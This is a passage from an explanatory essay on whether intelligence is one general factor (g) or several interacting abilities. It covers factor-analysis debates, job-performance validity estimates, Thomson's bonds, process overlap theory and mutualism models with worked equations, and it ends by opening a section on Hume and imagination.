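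The estimated size of *g* also depends on how it is calculated. In *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, Major (2010) criticises a popular shortcut, the first principal component. This is the weighted total that captures as much of the variation in the scores as possible. It includes variation specific to one test, so it makes *g* look bigger than it is. For the three imaginary tests, it puts *g*'s share of the variation at about 66 percent instead of 50. For three tests that didn't correlate at all, it would still give 33 percent. Major cites a survey of research published between 1994 and 2006, which found that about half of the exploratory analyses had identified *g* in this way.

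### Do different batteries give the same *g*?

Researchers can test whether *g* is only an average of the chosen tests by checking whether different batteries give different *g* factors. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues calculated *g* separately from three batteries that the same people had taken, and the three factors correlated completely. *Still just 1 g* (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008) repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. This was a harder check because the batteries included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The factors still correlated at 0.95 or higher, except those from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four similar sets of pattern puzzles. Its *g* had a correlation as low as 0.77 with the *g* from another battery.

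This is the best evidence that *g* is more than an accident of test design. The correlations are between factors, after the statistical model has removed specific skills and error, so IQ scores from two tests will agree less closely. The correlations also don't show what the factor is. Two decathlons with completely different events would probably rank a random crowd in much the same order, even though no single organ produces athletic ability.

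For measuring general ability, using a variety of tests matters more than including any particular one. Major notes that the general factors from batteries of eleven or more tests agree almost perfectly, while those from smaller batteries agree less closely. In 1987 Robert Thorndike added 17 extra tests, one at a time, to six batteries of eight tests each, to see whether each test had the same loading on the general factor in every battery. The loadings from different batteries typically correlated at 0.85, but in the worst case at only 0.52.

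To save time, researchers often measure general intelligence (*g*) with Raven's Progressive Matrices alone. In this test, people pick the piece that completes a pattern of shapes, and some psychologists had called it a pure measure of *g*. Gilles Gignac tested that claim with three large samples in *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015). Raven's shared about 50 percent of its variance with *g* and another 10 percent with a narrower reasoning factor. About 25 percent was reliable but specific to Raven's, meaning that some people are consistently good at Raven's matrices in particular. Gignac suggested using four short Wechsler tests instead, which take about 14 minutes. His results fit Boring's 1923 claim that nobody could build a test of pure intelligence.

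### What the scores predict

Intelligence test scores predict school results very well. Deary, Strand and colleagues, in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children from a reasoning battery at age 11 to their national examinations at 16. General intelligence (*g*) correlated 0.81 with general examination performance when both were measured as factors, which removes most measurement error. It accounted for 58.6 percent of the variance in mathematics, 48 percent in English and 18.1 percent in art and design. School grades are a noisier measure, and across 240 samples of pupils their corrected correlation with intelligence is 0.54. Factors other than *g* also mattered in the English data, since girls had no advantage in *g* but did better than boys in most subjects. Hedrih (2026), in *General intelligence and a strong work ethic are the best predictors*,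 also reports that general ability and conscientiousness best predicted American college grades in data from the 1960s, and that knowledge of mathematics did not improve the prediction.

The link between general ability and job performance is more controversial. For two decades the standard figure for the correlation was 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces that figure to studies that compared scores on a US government aptitude battery with supervisors' ratings. The average observed correlation was 0.28. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and correcting for that raised the figure to 0.36. The last step, from 0.36 to 0.51, corrected for restriction of range. When an employer hires only high scorers, its staff's scores vary less and the correlation shrinks, as it did for knowledge among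 the imaginary physicists.

In these studies, however, employers hadn't used the test to hire anyone, and most of the people tested already had the job. The correction would have been right only if the employers' actual hiring methods had correlated at least 0.80 with the test, but Sackett and colleagues found no other method that correlated with ability much above 0.50. They dropped the correction, added data from Europe, and arrived at an estimate of 0.31.

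The estimate has fallen further since. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.23. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship* (2024), which covers 153 samples from this century and 40,740 people, reports an observed correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. The estimated share of differences in job performance that general ability explains has therefore dropped from 26 percent to about 5 percent. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same prepared questions, are now the strongest predictor, at 0.42.

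Defenders of ability tests dispute this. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* argues that the scores of existing staff may be bunched after all, because employers have always valued general ability, and that the new figure ignores job complexity. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, trace the dispute to older arguments over the same government data. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) continues the case for the tests. The defenders are right that some bunching is likely, as Sackett and colleagues concede, but that justifies only a small correction, and the old one added 42 percent. The true figure is probably somewhat above the new estimates and well below 0.51.

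Scores for specific abilities could also support a several-abilities view if they predicted things that *g* can't. For job performance they rarely do. Murphy (2017), in *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?*, accepts this result but argues that it led psychologists to abandon research on specific abilities too early. According to *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), specific abilities do improve long-range forecasts of important social outcomes. These findings are compatible because a supervisor's overall rating covers many kinds of work, so a general score can predict it well, while a choice between engineering and law may well depend on whether someone is better with shapes or with words.

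### Is *g* a thing?

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. He argued that they had calculated a statistic and then talked as if they had found something in the head. He pointed out that his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the distance between galaxies had all risen over the same ten years. These numbers are highly correlated and yield a strong general factor, but that factor doesn't correspond to any real thing.

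Gould also argued, on more technical grounds, that *g* can't be real because it appears or disappears depending on which factors psychologists choose. Factors are like the grid lines on a map. A cartographer can turn the grid without moving any towns, and only their coordinates change. Psychologists can likewise rotate their factors so that several separate abilities replace *g*, and the new factors reproduce the correlations exactly as well.

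The usual reply to the rotation argument is that rotating the axes doesn't change the correlations between the tests, which are all positive. For separate abilities to fit the tests neatly, they have to correlate with each other, which produces a general factor again. This reply succeeds, but it defends only the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among the tests. Defenders answer the charge of reification by noting that *g* is heritable and correlates with things outside the tests, such as school results and brain size, unlike the factor in the example of Swiss cheese and turtles. But neither fact shows that *g* is a single thing. A decathlon total correlates with muscle mass and is presumably heritable too, yet it is a sum of scores from ten events.

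Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *What Is IQ?*, sharpen Gould's charge. Whenever all the tests in a battery correlate positively, a general factor follows by mathematical necessity. They argue that explaining the correlations by *g* is therefore an "illusion of explanation", because *g* only restates in a more sophisticated way that the tests correlate. They see an IQ score as an index of several specific abilities, as a price index is of several prices. This seems right as a criticism of anyone whose only evidence for a general cause is the general factor, but it doesn't show that there is no general cause. Psychologists have also proposed explanations that don't need a general cause. One is that abilities help each other grow, which Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, describe as the first real challenge to Spearman's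 model in almost a century.

### From Thurstone to CHC theory

In 1938, the psychologist Louis Thurstone analysed a large battery of tests and replaced Spearman's general factor, *g*, with seven primary mental abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He first assumed that these abilities were uncorrelated, which clearly contradicted Spearman, but another analyst showed that a general factor could account for the same data. Thurstone had also tested university students, whose abilities vary less than most people's, and this would have weakened the correlations. He later allowed his primary abilities to correlate, which described the data better but left him with little case against *g*.

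Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, divided general ability into two broad ones. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve new problems that learned routines don't cover, such as a matrix puzzle. Crystallised knowledge is what people have learned, such as the meanings of words. The two correlate, which Cattell explained by saying that people use their reasoning to learn. But fluid reasoning starts to decline in early adulthood while vocabulary usually holds up into a person's sixties, and the two would decline together if both were simply *g*.

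Cattell's student John Horn added more broad abilities, including visual processing, auditory processing and speed, but refused to put a general factor above them. He regarded the general factor as a jumble of abilities that changed with the set of tests used. John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 datasets for a 1993 book, did put a general factor, *g*, at the top, though he admitted that its character depends on the tests used to measure it. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model combines their work. Narrow abilities, such as knowing what words mean, are at the bottom. Above them are about ten broad abilities, such as crystallised knowledge, and most versions have a general factor at the top.

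*More Than “Just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) describes a paradox in CHC studies that the layers help to explain. Among the broad abilities, fluid reasoning is usually the closest to *g*, and some researchers think the two are identical. Among individual tests, however, tests of knowledge have the highest loadings on *g*. Major reports a simple arithmetic explanation. If *g* affects a test through a broad ability, the test's loading on *g* is its loading on that ability multiplied by the ability's correlation with *g*. Suppose that fluid reasoning correlates 0.95 with *g*, but a matrix test is a narrow task and loads only 0.70 on fluid reasoning. Its loading on *g* is then 0.67. If crystallised knowledge correlates 0.85 with *g* and a vocabulary test loads 0.90 on it, the vocabulary test's loading on *g* is 0.77, which is higher because the test measures its own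 broad ability better. So a vocabulary test can be a good sign of general intelligence among people who grew up with the language, even if knowing words doesn't make anyone intelligent.

### Gardner's intelligences and Sternberg's abilities

In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner went much further than Thurstone and proposed seven separate intelligences, later adding an eighth. The eight are linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic (recognising plants, animals and other natural kinds). He relied less on correlations than on evidence from prodigies, brain damage and the skills different cultures value. He suspected that scores on conventional tests correlate largely because nearly all the tests require language and logic on paper.

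Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences in *Beyond g* (2006). They chose two tests for each of the eight intelligences and gave all sixteen to 200 adults. If the intelligences were independent, each test should have correlated with its partner and hardly at all with the other fourteen. Instead, the study found a large general factor, on which the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests loaded substantially. The tests that involved the senses, movement or personality loaded less, and the bodily-kinaesthetic tests loaded especially weakly.

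Gardner replied that most of these tests again relied on linguistic and logical skill, so they hadn't measured his intelligences. He may be right about some of them, but he hadn't supplied better tests, and a theory can't be disproved if every unwelcome correlation is blamed on the test. The results support him only on music and movement, and whether to call skill in dancing an intelligence or a talent is largely a question of vocabulary.

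Robert Sternberg proposed three abilities: analytical, creative and practical. Creative ability is closer to imagination than anything on Thurstone's list. Sternberg accepted that scores on conventional tests correlate, but thought this was because the tests mostly measure the kind of analytical ability that schools reward. If so, the general factor covers only that narrow range. His test scored the three abilities separately. Nathan Brody reanalysed the data in 2003 and found that the three scores correlated with each other and with ordinary measures of *g*, so they were less separate than the theory required. Practical know-how can still matter at work, but that doesn't show it is an independent kind of intelligence.

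### Rational thinking

Keith Stanovich has better evidence that intelligence tests leave something out, though he doesn't claim to have found another intelligence. He argues that they miss much of rational thinking, which includes weighing evidence fairly and avoiding predictable errors of judgement. In one experiment, he and Richard West told American students about a car that was far more likely than an ordinary family car to kill people in other vehicles in a crash. Nearly four in five thought the American government should ban it when it was a German car, but only about half thought Germany should ban it when it was an American car. Students with high scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, showed this bias about as much as students with lower scores. Several other biases were also almost unrelated to test scores.

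University students, like those Thurstone tested, vary less in ability than the general population, so the true correlations may be somewhat higher. Other kinds of rational thinking, such as reasoning about probabilities, do correlate with test scores. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak combined many kinds in one long test of rationality, and the total score correlated roughly 0.7 with cognitive ability. So an intelligent person is likely to reason well about probabilities but may be no fairer than anyone else when judging a car from their own country.

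### What brain damage shows

Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares another, which seems to show directly that abilities are separate. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. The men couldn't reliably tell a sentence about a man killing a lion from one about a lion killing a man. They could still subtract two numbers in either order and solve sums with brackets, where the order of operations matters as much as word order does in a sentence.

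Brain damage can also impair reasoning while leaving knowledge intact. John Duncan and colleagues (1995) described three patients with frontal lobe damage who still had Wechsler IQs of 125 or more but scored over 20 points lower on a test of fluid reasoning. The Wechsler battery at that time relied heavily on knowledge that the patients had acquired before the damage and still retained.

Such cases show that one part can work when another doesn't, but they don't contradict the general factor, because correlations concern differences between people. A man who loses his left arm can still use his right arm, yet across people the lengths of left and right arms correlate almost perfectly.

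Varley's patients could still do arithmetic after losing their language, but they had learned it decades earlier at school, through spoken lessons. Their cases therefore don't show that the two abilities developed independently. Language may have been necessary for learning arithmetic even if the patients no longer needed it to calculate.

Two abilities that can work separately may still depend on each other in ordinary use. A man who can subtract but can't understand sentences will fail a simple word problem, because it requires both skills. Abilities may also be less separate than the clearest cases suggest. Juliana Baldo and colleagues (2010) found that stroke patients with language problems did worse on Raven's matrices, particularly on items that required working out a relation rather than matching a pattern. Language may help people reason about shapes, or the strokes may have damaged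 areas that serve both abilities.

### How far hierarchies reconcile the two views

Hierarchical models such as CHC theory largely reconcile the two sides by including both a general factor, as Spearman's followers wanted, and broad abilities that differ within one person, as Thurstone's did. Two people with the same IQ can have very different profiles, so reporting both the total and the broad scores loses less information than reporting either alone. In practice, psychologists have focused mostly on the general factor. Stankov (2017), in *Overemphasized “g”*, calls this emphasis a hindrance and complains that psychologists have neglected the lower levels of the hierarchy, including abilities tied to particular senses.

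The models do less to reconcile the two sides' views of what causes the correlations. Horn said that the broad abilities merely correlate, and Carroll said that they have a common factor. With three broad abilities, the two descriptions usually fit equally well, for the same reason that three tests couldn't refute Spearman's model. With more abilities, a model with a common factor can fail to fit, but even a perfect fit wouldn't show what causes the common factor.

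Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, examined a more demanding prediction. If *g* affects tests only through broad abilities, such as verbal ability, then all verbal tests must reflect *g* and purely verbal ability in the same proportion. For example, suppose that verbal ability correlates 0.8 with *g*, and that vocabulary and comprehension load 0.90 and 0.75 on verbal ability. Their loadings are then 0.72 and 0.60 on *g*, and 0.54 and 0.45 on purely verbal ability, so the ratio of the *g* loading to the purely verbal loading is 4 to 3 for both tests. The rival bi-factor model lets *g* affect each test directly and in any proportion. It has fitted better in more than 90 percent of published comparisons.

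A more flexible model will often fit better even when it is wrong, so Kan and colleagues simulated 3,000 sets of scores, 1,000 from each of three models: the hierarchy, the bi-factor model, and a network in which abilities affect each other directly and there is no *g*. They used values from the fourth edition of the Wechsler battery, then fitted all three models to every simulated set. Results from real people resembled those from the simulated network but not those from the simulated bi-factor model. This makes a network a plausible explanation but doesn't show that it is the right one.

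If Kan and colleagues are right, the general factor at the top of the hierarchy is like general health. A doctor could rank patients by general health and use the ranking to predict who will be alive in ten years, but general health summarises the state of their hearts, lungs and kidneys rather than causing it.

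## Can interdependent abilities look like one general ability?

Interdependent abilities can look exactly like one general ability. If different tests use some of the same small processes, or if abilities help each other grow, all the scores will correlate positively and produce a general factor (*g*), even if no general ability exists. To find out which explanation is right, psychologists have studied how the same people change over the years. They have found some evidence that abilities help each other grow, though the effect is probably too small to explain all of *g*.

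### Thomson's bonds

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that correlations like Spearman's could arise without a general factor. He later proposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, which he called bonds. He refused to say exactly what a bond was, so it could be an inherited trait, a habit or a piece of information. In his model, each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the combined strength of those bonds.

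Suppose there are 100 bonds, each varying independently and by the same amount from person to person.

1. An arithmetic test draws on 64 of the bonds and a vocabulary test on 49.
2. Because the selections are random, the tests should have about 0.64 × 0.49 × 100 = 31.36 bonds in common.
3. Only the common bonds make the two scores rise and fall together. The correlation is the number of common bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals, or 31.36 ÷ √(64 × 49) = 0.56.

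If the tests draw on fractions *p* and *q* of *N* bonds, the same calculation gives *pqN* ÷ √(*pN* × *qN*), which simplifies to √(*pq*). A puzzle test that draws on 36 of the bonds should therefore correlate √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 with arithmetic and √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 with vocabulary. (With only 100 bonds, the luck of the draw would shift these figures a little.)

These are the same three correlations that the one-factor model gave for tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which are the square roots of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. The same method works for any set of positive loadings, so any table of correlations that fits Spearman's model also fits Thomson's. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, conclude that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling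 Model* (2010) suggests one possible way to tell them apart. In Spearman's model, people's expected scores on all the tests must lie along one straight line, whereas Thomson's model has no such restriction. But real scores scatter widely around the expected ones, so the line might be hard to see.

For one version of his theory, with only 12 bonds, Thomson reported working out 1,078,110 correlations by hand. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, thinks the effort was wasted, because the bonds are just general intelligence "sliced and diced into pieces". Any bond can contribute to any test, and the share of bonds that a test uses is its loading on *g* under another name.

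The calculation partly supports Tredoux. The total of a person's bonds should correlate 0.8 with the arithmetic test, 0.7 with vocabulary and 0.6 with puzzles, and it accounts for all the correlations between the tests, just as *g* does. But it is only a total, so two people could have the same total without sharing a single strong bond, and a scientist looking for one thing that made them equally intelligent would not find it. Spearman's phrase "or group of functions" had allowed for this.

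Tredoux has a better objection to bonds as a description of thinking. Difficult problems usually require several steps in the right order, and using more bonds at once wouldn't supply the order. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, and that brain damage can be very specific. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that all these findings are robust. A more serious problem is that purely random selection produces one common factor and no groups, so Thomson's simple model fails on the Wechsler tests for the same reason as Spearman's.

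### Shared processes as bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) corrects this fault by making the selection less random. As Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain it, every test draws on the same pool of general processes, so all the tests correlate. Only tests with similar content also share specific processes, so verbal tests form one group and spatial tests another. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, identify the general processes with executive attention, which includes keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. They stress that there are several such processes, not one.

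In this theory the executive processes are bottlenecks. Suppose that a verbal problem has an executive part and a verbal part, and that failing either part means failing the problem. Someone who manages the executive part 50 percent of the time and the verbal part 90 percent of the time will solve 45 percent of such problems. Perfect verbal skill would raise that only to 50 percent. The same ceiling applies to this person's spatial problems, however good their spatial skill is. (AI systems can have bottlenecks too.)

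People with weak executive processes should therefore do badly on everything, while people with strong ones can be good with words and bad with shapes. So the theory predicts tests will correlate more strongly among low scorers. Some studies have found this pattern, but others haven't.

Kovacs and Conway also simulated test scores from their theory without including a single general ability. A model with a general factor at the top fitted the scores anyway.

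Process overlap theory partly resembles Spearman's theory because it accepts that a limited set of processes affects performance on every test. If those processes correlated very strongly with each other, they would be hard to distinguish from a general ability. Unlike Spearman's theory, however, process overlap theory implies that two people with the same low score might be limited by different processes and need different help.

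### Abilities that help each other grow

A biologist who surveyed lakes might find that the ones with clear water also had more fish and a greater variety of plants. These measurements would yield a general factor of lake quality. Because the water, fish and plants all affect each other, the biologist wouldn't need a single underlying substance to explain it. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed that cognitive abilities also affect each other as they develop, an explanation they called mutualism. For example, better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which in turn help the child use short-term memory more efficiently.

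Their equation for the growth of one ability comes from mathematical ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the present level of ability *i*, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ is its growth rate.
- Kᵢ is its capacity, the level it would reach without help. Van der Maas and colleagues think of this mainly as a biological limit.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and Σ adds up the help from all the other abilities.

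The first half of the equation describes an ability growing on its own. It grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at its capacity. The second half adds growth that increases with the level of the other abilities.

Growth stops when the two halves cancel out. Dividing everything by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ then leaves a simple rule, which is that each ability settles at its own capacity plus the help it receives. For two abilities that help each other to the same degree, *c*, this means:

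x₁ = K₁ + cx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + cx₁

Substituting each equation into the other gives:

x₁ = (K₁ + cK₂) ÷ (1 − c²) and x₂ = (K₂ + cK₁) ÷ (1 − c²)

For example, if *c* is 0.5, a child with capacities of 12 for vocabulary and 6 for reasoning will end up at 20 and 16. The child's capacity for reasoning is half that for vocabulary, but reasoning reaches 80% of vocabulary's level because vocabulary helps it grow.

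Now suppose that the two capacities are completely independent across children and have the same variance, V. We can ignore the divisor 1 − c², which is the same for everyone. Each final level then has a variance of (1 + c²)V. Both levels contain both capacities, so they vary together by cV + cV, or 2cV. The correlation is therefore:

2c ÷ (1 + c²)

With *c* at 0.5 this is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. Two abilities that began with nothing in common have ended up correlating about as strongly as classics and French did among Spearman's schoolboys. (If *c* reached 1, the abilities would push each other up forever, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction".)

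When there are more abilities, they can correlate even if each helps the others much less. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities whose capacities were independent, and set the strength of the help between any two abilities at only 0.05. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. Solving the equations for this case shows that each ability settles at a level proportional to its own capacity plus one-fifth of the sum of all 16 capacities. All of a person's abilities therefore include the same sum, which acts as *g*. As with Thomson's bonds, it is only a total, and one person may owe a high total to an excellent memory, another to a gift for language, and a third to having no weak capacities.

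Abilities don't have to help each other equally, and some can even harm others. When van der Maas and colleagues varied the effects at random, so that about a fifth were harmful, the positive manifold still appeared. When they divided the abilities into four groups and made the help stronger within groups (0.08) than between them (0.02), the simulation produced four correlated group factors with a general factor above them, as in CHC theory. In the model, an ability's starting level and growth rate don't affect its final level, which explains why tests of infants hardly predict intelligence at 18.

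If abilities take time to affect each other, the general factor should be weak in small children, but Gilles Gignac has argued that it is stable from about the age of three. The 2006 paper offers a possible explanation: raising the help abilities give each other from 0.05 to 0.065 makes the general factor reach full strength almost at once. But by the same equations, 16 abilities that helped each other that much would end up correlating at about 0.99, far more than real abilities do, and above 0.067 they would never stop growing. Mutualism could explain Gignac's finding more easily if children's capacities were already somewhat correlated.

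### Does knowledge build reasoning, or only the reverse?

In Cattell's investment theory, people use fluid reasoning to acquire crystallised knowledge, but knowledge doesn't improve reasoning in return. According to mutualism, it does. According to *g* theory, neither affects the other, because both depend on general ability. All three theories can produce the same correlations on any one day, but they make different predictions about who will improve.

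Earlier studies of investment had given contradictory results. In one, preschool children's self-control and attention predicted how much their vocabulary grew over the school year, but their vocabulary didn't predict growth in self-control or attention. Other studies found no effect, or an effect only in the opposite direction. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* that nobody had yet compared all three theories directly.

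They gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 two tests from a short Wechsler battery, one on defining words and the other on completing matrix puzzles. About a year and a half later, 566 of them took both tests again. Average scores hardly changed (matrix scores rose from 29.0 to 29.6, for instance), but some people improved much more than others.

Kievit and colleagues then fitted three models of these changes. In the *g* model, both scores reflect a person's general ability on each occasion. In the investment model, a person's first reasoning score also affects the gain in vocabulary. The mutualism model adds an effect of the first vocabulary score on the gain in reasoning. Apart from the *g* model, each is a version of this equation:

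gain in one ability = β × its own starting level + γ × the other ability's starting level

β was negative, as usual, because people who start high have less room to improve and are more likely to have been lucky the first time. The interesting number is γ. Both γs were positive. For people who began at the same level of reasoning, those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and the reverse was also true.

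On a standard measure of the mismatch between model and data, where lower is better, *g* scored 30.1, investment 26.3 and mutualism 0.1. The mutualism model had one more adjustable number than the others, but it still fit much better after a penalty for that. By one calculation, it was about 20 million times more likely than either rival to be the best of the three. That calculation compares only three simple models, so it doesn't mean that mutualism is almost certainly true. The effects were also small. Vocabulary explained about 4 percent of the differences in reasoning gains, and reasoning explained about 2 percent of the differences in vocabulary gains.

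Kievit and colleagues predicted that younger children would show stronger effects because their abilities are changing faster. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) tested this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, using results from 227 children whom other researchers had tested at about six, seven and eight. The two tests were the same as before, and the analysis was almost the same. Mutualism again fit the data best, followed by investment and then *g*. The table gives the size of each effect, where 0 means no effect.

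| Effect | Ages 14–25 | From 6 to 7 | From 7 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary on gains in reasoning | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning on gains in vocabulary | about 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

All four effects were stronger in the children, as predicted, although the differences in the second row could be due to chance. The effect of vocabulary on reasoning, which investment theory leaves out, was the larger one at every age.

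Even with only two tests, Kievit and colleagues' method could have chosen the *g* model, at least if *g* develops in the simple way they assumed. When they simulated 1,000 sets of scores in which *g* was the cause, the method correctly chose the *g* model 999 times.

Measurement error could also make vocabulary predict gains in reasoning without causing them. A girl who has a bad day with the matrices will probably do better next time. If she has a large vocabulary, her low score is more likely to reflect a bad day, since the two abilities correlate. Kievit and colleagues allowed for the known unreliability of the tests in the second study, and the results hardly changed. They also ran an analysis that separates a child's stable level from year-to-year ups and downs, and the effects still went in both directions. These checks make measurement error a less likely explanation, but they can't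 rule out some third influence, such as a good teacher, that improves one ability a year before the other.

Knowing more words could help children reason about patterns of shapes. Children with better language may find it easier to break a puzzle into rules and keep the rules in mind. A large vocabulary might also help indirectly, by making a child seem clever, so that teachers move the child to a harder class, which improves reasoning. Both would count as mutualism, but only the first would still work in a school that put everyone in the same class.

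Studies of other abilities have had mixed results. One group found mutual effects between counting and addition and between multiplication and division. Another found them between reading and IQ in most children, but not in children with dyslexia. Some pairs of abilities have shown no effect, and the correlations between abilities don't always increase with age, as they should under the simplest version of mutualism. Mutualism requires only that most of the effects be positive, so these failures don't refute it, but they make it hard to say how much of the positive manifold it explains. Kievit and colleagues themselves think that early general differences and mutual help most likely work together.

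### Training, schooling and genes

Training one ability mostly doesn't improve the others, although it should if abilities help each other. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) reports that brain training, music and chess have limited benefits beyond the skills people practise.

This is strong evidence against the two-ability example. With *c* at 0.5, a lasting gain of ten points in vocabulary would eventually add five points to reasoning, and researchers would have noticed that in training studies. It is weaker evidence against the version with 16 abilities, where a lasting improvement of one standard deviation in one ability raises each of the others by only about a sixth of a standard deviation. A training course that improved memory by half a standard deviation would raise reasoning by about a twelfth of a standard deviation.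 To have a good chance of detecting that, researchers would need more than 2,000 people in each group and would have to wait for the effect to develop. So weak transfer is compatible with correlations of 0.5, as long as each ability is helped by many others.

The model also predicts that many gains will fade. An ability settles at a level that depends on capacities and mutual help, so a temporary boost disappears unless something maintains it. The benefits of preschool programmes do tend to fade in the years after the children leave. Lövdén and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the children go back to the same schools and surroundings as everyone else.

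Schooling is a better test than a training course because it lasts for years and covers many subjects. When governments raised the school-leaving age, each extra year of school raised IQ by about two points, measured long after the pupils had left. Comparisons of children born just before and just after the school-entry cut-off show a gain of about five points per year, but those children took the tests while still at school. Pupils improved in fluid reasoning as well as knowledge. However, models in which schooling affects particular skills fit the data better than models in which it affects *g*.

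If *g* is a cause, this means that schooling raises IQ scores without changing what they are supposed to measure, but if *g* only summarizes abilities, schooling has nothing beyond those abilities to improve. Lövdén and colleagues point out that the evidence can't show which view is right. It is still a slight problem for mutualism. If the skills that children learn at school spread strongly to all their other abilities, schooling should eventually produce what looks like a rise in *g*, so the spread is probably weak or slow.

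The last objection is that the genetic evidence seems to require a general biological cause. Twin studies attribute 50 to 80 percent of the differences in test scores to genes, and people who inherit an advantage in one ability tend to inherit advantages in others. But mutualism can produce shared genetic influence from separate genes. If a gene improves only memory, and memory helps vocabulary to grow, the gene will be associated with vocabulary too. In the version with 16 abilities, about 29 percent of the variance in any one ability comes from the capacities of the other 15. If those capacities were entirely genetic, that 29 percent would be genetic too.

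Mutualism also fits the rise in heritability from about 10 percent in infancy to about 70 percent in late adolescence. Early scores depend on starting levels and growth rates, and the genetically influenced capacities only affect scores later. But the basic model can't reproduce the finding that tests with higher loadings on *g* tend to be more heritable. To explain this, van der Maas and colleagues had to let the genetic influences on different capacities correlate slightly, by less than 0.1, and they admit that this weakens the idea behind the model. A small general cause at the start of life, amplified as abilities strengthen one another, would fit the genetic evidence better than either theory alone.

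### What changes if *g* is an index

The readings of several cheap thermometers correlate because they have a common cause, the temperature. Averaging the readings cancels out their errors, and the average still measures the temperature if one thermometer is replaced with another. An index, such as the price index to which Kovacs and Conway compared IQ, only summarises its parts, so leaving one out changes what it measures.

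In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom conclude that if mutualism is right, *g* is an index and searching for it in the genes or the brain is useless. This goes slightly too far. In their 2017 model, some abilities are more central than others, and they suggest that working memory might correlate almost perfectly with *g*. If so, we could learn a lot about why people differ in *g* by studying the brain systems behind working memory. The suggestion also removes a possible way to prove them wrong, because in 2006 they had said that the best way to refute mutualism was to find a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*.

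Mutualism can also explain why different batteries give almost the same *g*. If we split the 16 simulated abilities into two batteries of eight, their general factors correlate perfectly. Because the abilities help one another, each contains a share of the same total, so any varied selection of them will recover it.

A test's loading is also a poor guide to what makes people intelligent. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated an ability that strongly helped all the others, and then one that received strong help from them. Each had the highest loading on *g* in its group. Vocabulary could have a high loading for either reason. If it helps other abilities, teaching children more words is a good way to make them better at many things, but if it mainly benefits from other abilities, the lessons will improve little besides their vocabulary.

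IQ scores predict examination results equally well whether they measure one general ability or summarize several interdependent ones, but the difference matters for test design. We can ask whether a thermometer's reading is correct, but for an index we can only ask whether the parts and their weights suit the purpose. A university choosing students and a doctor assessing a stroke patient may have good reasons to weight the same abilities differently, and neither would be measuring intelligence incorrectly.

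## What does imagination take from knowledge?

Imagination gets its materials from knowledge, as well as some understanding of how they fit together. People who lose much of their general knowledge struggle to imagine even an ordinary event in the coming year. Yet healthy people who know more are only slightly more inventive on creativity tests, and experts sometimes miss an answer that a beginner would find.

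### Hume's golden mountain

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that imagination is much less free than it seems. People imagine a golden mountain by joining two ideas they already have, gold and mountain. Hume thought the mind can only combine, rearrange, enlarge or shrink what experience supplies.

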